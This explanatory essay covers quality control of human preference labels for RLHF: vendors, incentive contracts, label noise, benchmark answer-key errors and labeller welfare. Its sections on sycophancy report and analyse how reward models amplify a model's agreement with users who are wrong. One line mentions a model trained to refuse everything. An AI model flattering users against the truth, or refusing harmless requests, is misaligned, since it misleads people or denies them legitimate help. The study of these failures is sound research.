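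Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of their four datasets, a reviewer would need to check 100 to 500 samples per labeller to reduce the risk of misjudging her to a reasonable level. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the reviewer knows exactly how the public would divide on each comparison. A labeller might produce 1,000 labels a week, so weekly reviews would mean redoing a large part of her work. They observe that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

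They propose a cheaper method called self-consistency monitoring. The developer slips some comparisons back into the queue and checks whether the labeller gives the same answer twice. A careful judgement matches its repeat with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ (delta) allows for honest wavering, and a coin flip matches half the time. Overall, the labels match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.02, a value the researchers use in their own calculations, the careful labeller gives the same answer again 94.1 per cent of the time and the half-careful one 74.5 per cent. The formula no longer depends on how divided the public is, because the method compares each person only with herself. This is an advantage for contested judgements, but it shrinks if people waver more on those judgements, which seems likely. At δ = 0.5, for example, the two rates are 72.5 and 62.5 per cent.

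Self-consistency checks also miss labellers who make the same mistake every time. A labeller who always prefers the longer answer, or who has misread the guideline and treats every refusal as safe, will repeat the error and get a perfect score. The effort model doesn't account for such labellers because it treats every careless label as a coin flip. Gold questions can catch them if the set includes some where the shorter answer is correct or a refusal is unnecessary, so a developer should use both checks.

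Finally, companies measure time. They can use a timer to catch someone who rates two long answers in four seconds, but a tight target also gives careful raters a reason to skim. Fortune (2023) described this pressure on the contractors who rated Google's chatbot Bard. One of them, Stackhouse, said an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen, the vendor, was responsible for all performance reviews; Appen did not respond to the magazine. Screen-recording software can reveal more, but it intrudes somewhat on the labeller's privacy and cannot show whether she thought about what was on the screen.

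### Labellers who ask a chatbot

A labeller who pastes every task into a chatbot may do well on nearly all of these checks, even though the developer is paying for a person's judgement and getting another model's. The chatbot is fast, and it will usually answer gold questions correctly because almost everyone knows the answers. It will also tend to give the same answer when a task is repeated or when other labellers use it, which raises both self-consistency and agreement.

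Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West made an early attempt to measure how many crowd workers use AI for their tasks in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, then used keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text to detect AI use. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. In a second study of summaries that year, a larger team estimated the figure at about 30 per cent when workers had no instructions about AI use. It fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use chatbots and made copying harder.

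These numbers don't apply directly to preference labels. The first study had only 44 workers, and it is more tempting to have a chatbot write a summary than to have it pick the better of two answers. But chatbots are now much better, and a click leaves no text for a classifier to examine, so it would be rash to assume that the rate has fallen.

Nvidia let HelpSteer3's labellers search the web but banned them from using chatbots, and both of its vendors took steps to enforce the ban. Labellers also had to justify each preference in a sentence or two. Written reasons help reviewers spot gibberish, but they are weak protection against chatbot use, because a chatbot writes plausible reasons more easily than most people do.

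### Paying for care

A developer that cannot see how careful a labeller was can still try to reward care through her pay. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for effort it cannot observe. In Liu and colleagues' version, the developer announces how pay will depend on *n* checked labels, and the labeller then chooses the η that gives her the best balance of pay and effort. The developer's loss is the difference between what it would gain if it could see η and what it gains under this arrangement.

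They compare two simple contracts. A binary contract pays a base wage plus a fixed bonus if enough of the checked labels pass. A linear contract raises pay steadily with the share that pass. As *n* grows, the losses shrink in proportion to these quantities:

- Binary contract: 1/√(*I* · *n* · log *n*)
- Linear contract: 1/(*I* · *n*)

The Fisher information *I* measures how much one checked label reveals about care. If a label passes with probability (1 + *c*η)/2, then *I* = *c*²/(1 − *c*²η²), with η set at the level the company would ideally want.

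Checking 400 labels instead of 100 cuts the linear contract's loss to a quarter, but the binary contract's only to about 44 per cent. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under these assumptions, no contract can make the loss shrink at a faster rate than the linear one. The quality of the checks matters as much as their number. For a gold question, *c* is 2*p* − 1. At η = 0.9, a question on which 95 per cent of people agree carries about 57 times as much information as one on which 60 per cent agree, so the company would need about 57 times as many of the 60 per cent questions to keep the linear contract's loss the same.

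The bonus does worse because it rewards care only near the pass mark. A labeller comfortably above the mark gains almost nothing from further care, so she relaxes until she is at real risk of missing the bonus, and sometimes she then misses it through bad luck. Most people dislike having their wages depend on luck, so the company has to pay them extra to accept the risk. Under the linear contract, one unlucky check reduces her pay only slightly.

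If labellers were indifferent to risk, a linear contract could eliminate the loss whatever the number of checks. But people who earn a few cents a task are unlikely to be indifferent to risk. Liu and colleagues note in the golden-questions paper that bonuses do have one advantage, because a company can set the pass mark to keep labellers close to a chosen standard. A linear contract does not guarantee this.

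These theorems describe an idealised labeller. To get some evidence about real ones, the golden-questions team ran an experiment on Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. They showed 90 people nine pairs of answers each and asked which answer in each pair was safer. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like all the others, while the other 45 saw the same two questions with a line identifying them as an attention check and instructions on which answer to pick. The researchers then compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining seven questions.

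| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed one or both | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like ordinary work | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Announces itself | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless people better, as the theory predicts. But the two gaps differ by only about four percentage points, which is less than a third of one question out of seven, and each group had 45 people. The other seven questions also had fairly clear answers, so the result is little evidence about contested judgements. Because everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment cannot show whether the bonus made anybody more careful.

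Two gold questions are very few. Under the effort model, a half-careful labeller would get both right 56 per cent of the time, even if every careful reader agreed on the answers.

### The vendor in the middle

In both papers, the hypothetical company pays the labeller directly. When a developer uses a vendor instead, the vendor knows who did the work, how long they took, how many failed the entry test and what their supervisors told them, but the developer may know none of this.

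HelpSteer3 is a mild example of a buyer being unable to explain a difference in its labels. Nvidia wrote the guideline and bought the labels from two companies. Scale AI supplied the labellers for general, scientific and coding tasks, and Translated supplied those for languages other than English. Scale's labellers tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often expressed slight preferences. Wang and colleagues guessed that Scale might have trained its labellers, deliberately or not, to give strong verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts might have been easier.

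A vendor that charges by the label or the hour also has a reason to deliver volume. It may have to pay someone to redo each label it rejects.

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny analysed a comparable choice, whether a government should run a prison itself or pay a contractor. The contract can specify the basic service but not every aspect of quality that matters. The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *s*(*e*) but does damage *d*(*e*) to quality. He can also put effort *i* into improving quality, which is worth *q*(*i*) after costs. Each unit of effort costs him 1, and a prime marks the gain or damage from one more unit. The results for the three cases are as follows (the letters differ from the original's).

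| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both sides together | *s*′ − *d*′ = 1 | *q*′ = 1 |
| Private contractor | *s*′ = 1 | *q*′/2 = 1 |
| Public employee | λ(*s*′ − *d*′)/2 = 1 | λ*q*′/2 = 1 |

In the model, the contractor ignores the damage when he decides how much to cut costs, because he controls the prison and can make cuts without asking, while the government bears the harm. He has to negotiate payment for any improvement in quality, and he gets half of its value. A public employee needs approval for a cut, so the two sides account for the damage when they bargain. But he keeps only a fraction of any gain, and that fraction is smaller the easier he is to replace (λ runs from 0 for someone fully replaceable to 1 for someone irreplaceable). He therefore puts less effort than the contractor into both cutting costs and improving quality.

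Suppose a labelling vendor does a second round of review that its contract doesn't mention. It spends $1,000 of a manager's time working out how to drop that round, which saves it $1,500 but costs the developer $900 in worse labels. The vendor gains $500 without breaking the contract, but the two companies together lose $400.

In Hart and colleagues' model, contractors are always cheaper than employees, but the quality of their work may be higher or lower. Contracting out works well when cutting costs does little harm to quality. The case for keeping work in-house is strongest when that harm nearly cancels the saving, provided that employees also have decent incentives or there is little room to improve quality. In labelling, this favours vendors for tasks whose results a developer can easily check, and makes them riskier for contested safety judgements.

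### Whether the threat of leaving is enough

The prison argument assumes that the two sides are at least partly locked in, with no other prison for the government to use and no other customer for the contractor. Large developers are much freer because they already buy from several vendors. In June 2025, days after Meta invested in Scale AI, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale (Fortune, 2025). Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs, and OpenAI had already begun to wind the work down. The case shows that a developer can easily leave a vendor it relies on for little of its data.

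Hart and colleagues recognise that competition could change their result. If customers can judge quality for themselves and choose among rival suppliers, a supplier that makes harmful cuts loses business or has to accept a lower price. They add in a footnote that a government buying for the public can also replace a bad contractor, although it could replace a bad public provider too.

The difficulty for a developer is judging quality. In the prison model, both sides can see how good the service is, and the only obstacle is proving it to a court. With contested labels, the buyer may be unable to see the quality without hundreds of checks per labeller, and it cannot punish a decline it hasn't noticed. A buyer of labels is less locked in than a buyer of prison services, but quality is much harder to see, which is probably the greater problem.

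Two other assumptions fit labelling badly. Hart and colleagues assume that a further cost cut never does more damage than it saves, and they call this an important restriction. It may well fail here, since a vendor that saves a few thousand dollars on review could spoil a much more expensive training run. A later paper, *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, points out that they also assume government providers are easier to replace than private ones. In AI development, an in-house employee is often harder to replace than a vendor, for example after three years of work on the self-harm policy.

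A vendor that could easily be replaced next month has little reason to invest in better training, especially if the developer could pass the improved method to a rival. Switching vendors may not change the labellers much, since some work for several platforms at once.

A developer can do better by checking the vendor instead of each labeller. The 1,650 contested gold questions in the earlier example are far too many for one person, but the developer can afford to spread them across a vendor's whole workforce to estimate how careful its labellers are on average. That average would still hide a small group of spammers. The developer can also send the same tasks to two vendors and investigate where their labels differ. The vendor must not be able to recognise the checks, or it could assign them to its best people.

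### Spam on Scale AI's work for Google

The most detailed public account of a vendor's quality control failing is about Scale AI. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal Scale documents and interviewed former contractors. The documents cover Bulba Experts, a programme through which Scale was to provide specialists to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors overwhelmed the programme with what Scale called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

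Former contractors said many spammers were paid because Scale could not catch them all. Some of those it caught came back by disguising their location. A former manager who reviewed submissions said that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for, and that another Scale team once sent 800 spammers to the manager's group. Supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect AI text. Internal memos also called for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Because this measure screened people by location rather than the quality of their work, it shut out careful labellers in those countries and did little to stop anyone who could hide their location.

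Scale's spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and the documents showed safeguards that removed spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be largely true, because the documents describe what contributors submitted and Scale's reply is about what it delivered. Settling the matter would require publishing the error rate in the delivered labels, which only Scale and perhaps Google could know.

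*The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a critical blog post, also says that Scale hired for its expert programmes without proper vetting. It cites internal documents leaked in June 2025, apparently the same ones, so it adds little independent support. It also reports a separate investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while people on minimal pay did the work. If that is right, a customer learns little from the credentials of a vendor's recruits and should ask who produced the labels.

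In August 2025, after Meta had invested in Scale, TechCrunch reported that researchers in Meta's new AI laboratory also considered Scale's data poor and preferred to work with its competitors Surge AI and Mercor. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Meta denied a quality problem. Still, these researchers had used the data, so their opinion is more informative than that of contractors who saw only how it was produced.

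Quality control can also punish the wrong people. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes Scale spreadsheets, open to anyone with the link, that marked workers as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating" and listed some as "mistakenly banned". Such mistakes are predictable, since a vendor that gave 1,000 careful labellers the 20-question test described earlier would fail about 36 of them by chance. To contest the result, a labeller would need to know which answers were marked wrong, but the vendor has a reason to withhold this because it would reveal its gold questions.

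## What bad labels do to models and to test scores

No mix of gold questions, repeats and reviews catches every bad label, so developers always train on some. The harm depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether they are wrong in the same way.

### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that add up

The formula that links scores to labels in InstructGPT's reward model is called the Bradley–Terry model. Rearranged, it gives the lead in score that best fits the labels when answer A beats answer B in a share *p* of comparisons. This lead is the log-odds of *p*:

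*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If 90 per cent of careful readers would choose A, its lead should be 2.20. If a fifth of the labels are coin flips, which is how the effort model treats carelessness, A wins only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82 per cent of the comparisons, and its lead falls to 1.52. Coin flips shrink the lead but cannot reverse the preference, so a developer that buys more labels still becomes more certain of the right order.

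They do weaken some preferences more than others.

| Careful readers who choose A | A's share when a fifth of labels are coin flips | Lead without coin flips | Lead with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| 90% | 82.0% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 60% | 58.0% | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The top row might compare a safe reply to a suicidal user with one that describes a method, and the bottom row might compare two tones of voice. The first lead is about 11 times the second without coin flips, and six and a half times with them. Because a reward model combines everything into one score, random carelessness reduces the weight of a near-unanimous safety rule relative to mild preferences about style.

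Mistakes that labellers share do more harm than random ones. Suppose 60 per cent of careful readers prefer answer A to answer B, but a badly worded guideline leads 30 per cent of labellers to choose B every time. A then wins only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score B higher. Buying more labels makes the wrong result more certain. The chance that most labels favour A is 29 per cent with 11 labels, about 5 per cent with 101, and less than one in a million with 1,001. The agreement rate would not reveal the problem either, because two labellers would agree 51 per cent of the time with the faulty guideline and 52 per cent without it.

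### What happens when researchers spoil the labels

Researchers usually simulate bad labels by swapping some of them, so that the rejected answer counts as the preferred one. Swapping a tenth of the labels has the same average effect as replacing a fifth with coin flips, because half the coin flips will give the right label anyway.

Reward models can be trained on many wrong labels with little loss of accuracy, the usual measure of their quality. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reported that accuracy barely changed until 30 to 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reported a gradual decline on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, from 84.3 per cent with clean labels to 80.4 per cent when a quarter of the labels were random and 75.7 per cent when half were.

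A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer it scores higher. Random label errors shrink the gap between the two scores but mostly don't change their order. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's public preference dataset HH-RLHF with 0 to 50 per cent of the labels swapped. Swapping 10 per cent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which few auditors would notice. But the average gap halved when 16 per cent of the labels were swapped for the smaller model, and 33 per cent for the larger.

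To test whether this matters in use, Wu had another language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each damaged reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded the selections. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selected answers improved on a random choice, and with half swapped they were no better than random. Yet every damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would think the process was working. Answer length also partly replaced the labels as a basis for the scores. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped.

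The effect of label errors depends heavily on which comparisons they fall on. When Wu swapped the 30 per cent of labels with the clearest winners, the smaller model's preference flipped on 23 per cent of pairs. Swapping the 30 per cent that were the closest calls flipped it on 40 per cent, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. This second case is a shared error, because every close call was labelled the wrong way. Gold questions and expert reviews are also least informative on close calls.

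Some systematic errors do little damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a systematic shift in the ratings left accuracy on RewardBench between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent. A shift that affects all kinds of answers alike probably keeps most of them in the same order, whereas a mistake about refusals affects particular answers and may change how they rank.

All these experiments treat the original labels as clean, which they are not. Wu's 50 human participants agreed with HH-RLHF's labels only 56.1 per cent of the time. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers flipped the labels that their model disagreed with, 25 per cent of those in HH-RLHF and 20 per cent of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Language models trained on the flipped labels improved more than those trained on the originals. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) likewise reported that the fifth of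 the data with the weakest preferences hurt a reward model's performance, and that flipping those labels helped. These gains are good evidence that many labels were wrong, but they don't show that a fifth or more were, because flipping also makes the labels more consistent and so easier to learn from.

Developers can correct for some of this. Label smoothing, for example, trains the reward model to treat every label as slightly uncertain, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tests newer methods with 20 and 40 per cent of labels flipped. Wu objects that such corrections assume the developer can identify the pattern of the errors. That assumption is reasonable for errors labellers make when tired, but when a whole workforce shares a misunderstanding, usually nobody has noticed it.

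Asking labellers to justify their choices, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer3, may not help much. Wu's participants chose between pairs of answers and then explained each choice on a second page. On a fifth of the trials, they were shown the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9 per cent of the 200 substitutions. One person, who had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which was wrong. Participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, which made the substitutions harder to notice, and their original choices may have been sound. Still, a fluent explanation is evidently weak evidence that the recorded label matches the labeller's choice.

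### When labellers reward agreement

Labellers can share a bias that doesn't come from their instructions. In *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues linked human feedback to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and looked for a cause in existing preference data. Labellers were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

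This left open how a mild preference among labellers becomes a marked habit in a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. If optimisation runs to its ideal end point, the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* becomes

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*))

where π₀ is the probability before optimisation, *r* is the reward, and β is the strength of the optimisation. A weaker penalty for drifting from the original model means a larger β.

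Suppose labellers choose an answer that endorses the user's mistake over one that corrects it 55 per cent of the time, a bias that would be hard to find in the labels. Agreeing answers then have a lead of 0.20. If the model used to agree with false beliefs 20 per cent of the time and β is 5, its odds of agreeing grow by a factor of e^(5 × 0.20), or about 2.7, and the rate of sycophantic answers doubles to about 40 per cent.

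Training can make a model less sycophantic even when labellers prefer agreement more often than not. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when optimisation is weak and the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, the change in sycophancy depends on the log-odds of labellers choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one, averaged across all such pairs. Suppose labellers choose agreement 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. Agreement wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative because the strong preference for correction in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preference for agreement in the other nine. Optimisation therefore makes the model less sycophantic.

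They also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and either added a false belief from the user ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, having more answers to choose from increased sycophancy on those prompts and decreased it on the rest.

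These reward models scored truthful answers higher more often than not, and optimising against them made many answers more honest. The experiment is better evidence about reward models than about labellers. A reward model may score a correction too low because labellers disliked corrections or because it cannot identify the correct answer, and these faults need different remedies. Labellers might favour agreement because they find it kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistake.

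Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes do more harm when the same person writes a prompt and judges the answers. If they are right, a vendor could reduce sycophancy at little cost by giving the two jobs to different people. They also derive a penalty for agreement that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. But the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement automatically, which is difficult because agreement is often implied.

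### Whether distress changes what labellers prefer

A labeller's beliefs and manners are fairly stable, but their emotions, attention and self-control can change over a shift. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) call these the "rater state". They hypothesise that labellers under prolonged psychological strain come to prefer replies that comfort at once, validate without conditions, mirror the user's emotion and delay practical advice.

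In their model, a share *f* of labels comes from people in such a state, which raises their probability of preferring the comforting reply by δ. The overall preference for that reply moves from *p* to *p* + *f*δ. With *f* = 0.2, δ = 0.15 and an even starting preference, it rises from 50 to 53 per cent, which gives the comforting reply a lead of 0.12. At the β of 5 used above, optimisation would multiply the odds of that reply by about 1.8.

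The shift persists even if every labeller reacts independently, because it points in one direction. If labellers who share a vendor, a schedule and a queue of disturbing material also react alike, the developer would have far less evidence than it thinks about how large the shift is. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 labellers in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 who react independently.

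They make five predictions:

- A labeller's preference for unconditional validation grows with the amount of distressing material she has seen.
- The comforting style is strongest in a model's answers to prompts about trauma or loneliness, and close to normal in answers to factual questions.
- Models whose labellers worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation for each piece of advice or referral.
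- On borderline prompts, such as a user mentioning suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards supportive conversation over a formulaic refusal.

Only the first prediction concerns labellers directly, and testing it requires records that developers and vendors keep private. The other four could come true for unrelated reasons, such as a company wanting a warm chatbot or a guideline rewarding empathy. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions.

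Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that preference labellers change in this way, or that such a change has reached any particular model. They rely on reports of psychological harm among content moderators and safety labellers, whose work is similar but not the same. They also outline a pilot study that would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of an open model, Tülu 3. The study would show whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether labellers' distress caused that style.

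The arithmetic is sound and would apply to any condition that labellers share, but the predicted direction is much more speculative. Exhausted people might just as easily become numb and prefer the shorter reply. A developer could test this with fairly little effort by giving labellers the same comparisons early and late in a shift, or before and after a week of disturbing material. The self-consistency checks that Liu and colleagues propose already repeat comparisons, so a developer using them would mainly need to record when the labeller gave each answer and what they had seen beforehand.

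### Why a fault is hard to trace to a vendor

When a model turns out to be sycophantic or refuses harmless requests, the developer often cannot tell whose labels were responsible, because it has combined the work of several vendors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference datasets available for analysis do not reliably identify labellers, and that records of workload, breaks and earlier assignments are usually missing. Training also runs through several stages, often with different labellers at each, and a later stage can hide a fault that an earlier one introduced. A finished product may also depend on several reward models.

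The usual test wouldn't reveal the problem either. If one vendor supplied a fifth of the labels and chose every one at random, about a tenth of all the labels would be reversed. In Wu's experiment, that much error lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one point. A developer could therefore pay for a fifth of its labels, get nothing useful, and see almost no change in accuracy. If the vendor's labellers all make the same mistake, the developer may not see even that small drop, because it usually measures accuracy on labels set aside from the same supply. A reward model that has learned the mistake will score well on a test that contains it.

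The effects of bad labels also appear late. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset, was released with a scoring bug. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, but people found the error only months after release, by reading the data. By then, anyone could have trained a model on it. In a commercial chain, the vendor's contract may have ended and its labellers left by the time anyone finds such an error.

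A developer that suspects one vendor can train the reward model with and without that vendor's labels, if they are tagged, and compare the results. Chance differences between training runs can hide a moderate fault, however. Wu could detect even 10 per cent of swapped labels by training several models on each version of the data, but this costs more and requires a clean set for comparison. Even then, the developer would know only that the labels were bad, and the vendor could reply that its people had followed the guideline. OpenAI's own instructions were at fault when its safety labels produced a model that refused everything.

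Better records would help with most of these problems. A developer can store the vendor, a code for the labeller, the guideline version and the time with every label. This takes little effort if it starts on the first day, but the developer cannot reconstruct missing records afterwards. The same records would help against deliberately false labels, which are also a risk wherever strangers supply training data.

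### When the vendor also writes the exam

Some companies that sell training data also make the tests the public uses to compare the finished models. Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and runs a leaderboard for it. Surge AI made GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over 4,592 pages of documents, and Mercor publishes a series of benchmarks called APEX. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and ranks models, added GDP.pdf to its Intelligence Index in September, and it now counts for 5 per cent of the total.

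An answer key is a kind of label, and an error in it penalises every model that gets the question right. The benchmark presented in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how such errors can collect. It has 2,500 very difficult questions written by outside experts. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), contributors attempted more than 70,000 submissions, and the organisers automatically rejected any question that the models of the day answered correctly. About 13,000 questions got through, and reviewers reduced these to 2,500.

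This filter removes easy questions but lets through those with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers correctly won't match the key. If one submission in 20 had a wrong key and no model matched it, all 3,500 of them would have passed, making up 27 per cent of the 13,000 questions that did. The reviewers would then have had to find them among questions chosen for being hard to answer.

They missed many. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole set for Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs to flawed questions, which produced 1,143 revised questions, and Alibaba marked the remaining 689 as uncertain.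 One question asked how often a model should accept text that it had drafted itself. In theory, it should always accept the text, but the key's answer was "less than always", on the grounds that different computing routines on a graphics chip give slightly different numbers.

Almost three quarters of HLE's questions were revised or marked uncertain, but that share overstates how many were faulty. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score, and an uncertain question may be good. The change in scores is a better guide to how much the faults mattered.

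| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Questions with a revised problem or answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |

Gemini's score rose by 30 points on the revised questions and by about 8 on the full set, so roughly a quarter of the questions must have had a fault that affected scoring. The figures for the other models are similar. The corrections did not change the order of the models, but they narrowed some gaps, such as Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2, which shrank from seven points to five.

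Alibaba also has an interest, because it was correcting a test used to score its own models. Using models to check the questions could also have biased some corrections towards the answers that models tend to give. But experts made the final decisions, Alibaba published the revisions for others to inspect, and its Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8 points, no more than its rivals did.

The makers had already tried to clean up the test. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* explains that they paid people to report errors until March 2025. In April they removed every correctly reported error, along with questions that a web search could easily answer, and replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve. Scores hardly changed. Zhai and colleagues examined the resulting 2,500-question set, so the bounty had evidently missed many faults.

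The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In October 2026 it replaced the original in Artificial Analysis's index. A smaller set is easier to check, but whether it fixes the problems the audit found depends on which questions remain. One test would be to count how many of the 689 uncertain questions are still in it. Errors also matter more now that scores are higher. When the best model scored 8 per cent, it would have failed most of the faulty questions even if they had been sound. Claude Opus 5.5 now scores 68 per cent on HLE-Diamond, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), so even a few faulty questions could make up a substantial share of those it appears to get wrong.

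Apart from the errors, Scale AI has a conflict of interest because it sells training data to developers whose models it ranks. It could, even unintentionally, sell them material that resembles its test, and their models would then score higher than equally capable models from other developers. It also has a commercial reason to test the skills its labellers can teach. Phan and colleagues' paper lists its auditors as working at Scale AI, so this part of the checking was not independent of the company.

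The test has real safeguards against bias. The Center for AI Safety, which does not sell training data, shared the work. Scale AI publishes its rule for ranking models, which gives two models the same rank if the difference between them could be due to chance. It also keeps a private set of questions to detect models that have merely learned the public ones. Most importantly, the makers published the questions and answers, which allowed Alibaba to audit them. The audit gives no sign that the test favours Scale's customers, since the errors lowered every model's score, but it cannot rule out a subtler advantage from similar training data.

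Private tests protect against one of these problems but make the other worse. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, and Artificial Analysis now bases 60 per cent of its index on tests with private questions or answers. When it made this change, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Some of the increase may have occurred because models had been tuned to public tests, but the new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

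Outsiders cannot check a private answer key, however, so only its owner can find out whether it has as many errors as HLE did. A vendor that owns a private test also knows what questions its customers' models will face. It could address most of these problems by letting an outside auditor inspect the questions and by naming which of the tested developers buy its data. A vendor has less influence over the ranking when a separate firm chooses and weights the tests, as Artificial Analysis does, but running a test does not show whether its answer key is correct.

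## What the work does to labellers

To build a filter that catches descriptions of child abuse, a developer needs labelled examples, and somebody has to read them. A developer that buys those labels from a vendor usually lets the vendor set wages, arrange counselling and decide how much one person can read in a day. The best-documented example is OpenAI's work with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India.

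### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, describes the job based on hundreds of pages of OpenAI and Sama documents, including payslips, and interviews with four Sama employees.

GPT-3 had picked up violent, sexist and racist language from the internet. OpenAI wanted a second model that could detect such text, and needed labelled examples to train it. OpenAI confirmed that the detector would check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them and could also remove toxic text from the training data of later models. The Sama labels were therefore used to train a separate detector, unlike the rankings used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

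From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture, murder or suicide in graphic detail. The two companies signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama split around three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, received a basic salary of about $170 a month, a bonus of around $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for accuracy and speed. They took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the senior labellers who checked their work could take home up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. On these figures, labellers took home between 11 and 16 per cent of what OpenAI paid. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure,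 benefits, team leaders and quality analysts.

The companies and the employees disagree on several points.

| | Employees and documents | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | It set no productivity targets |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama managed pay |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two people had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time | It understood that one-to-one counselling was on offer |
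| Why the work ended | Managers blamed press coverage of Sama's work for Facebook | OpenAI asked for illegal images | The image request was a miscommunication |

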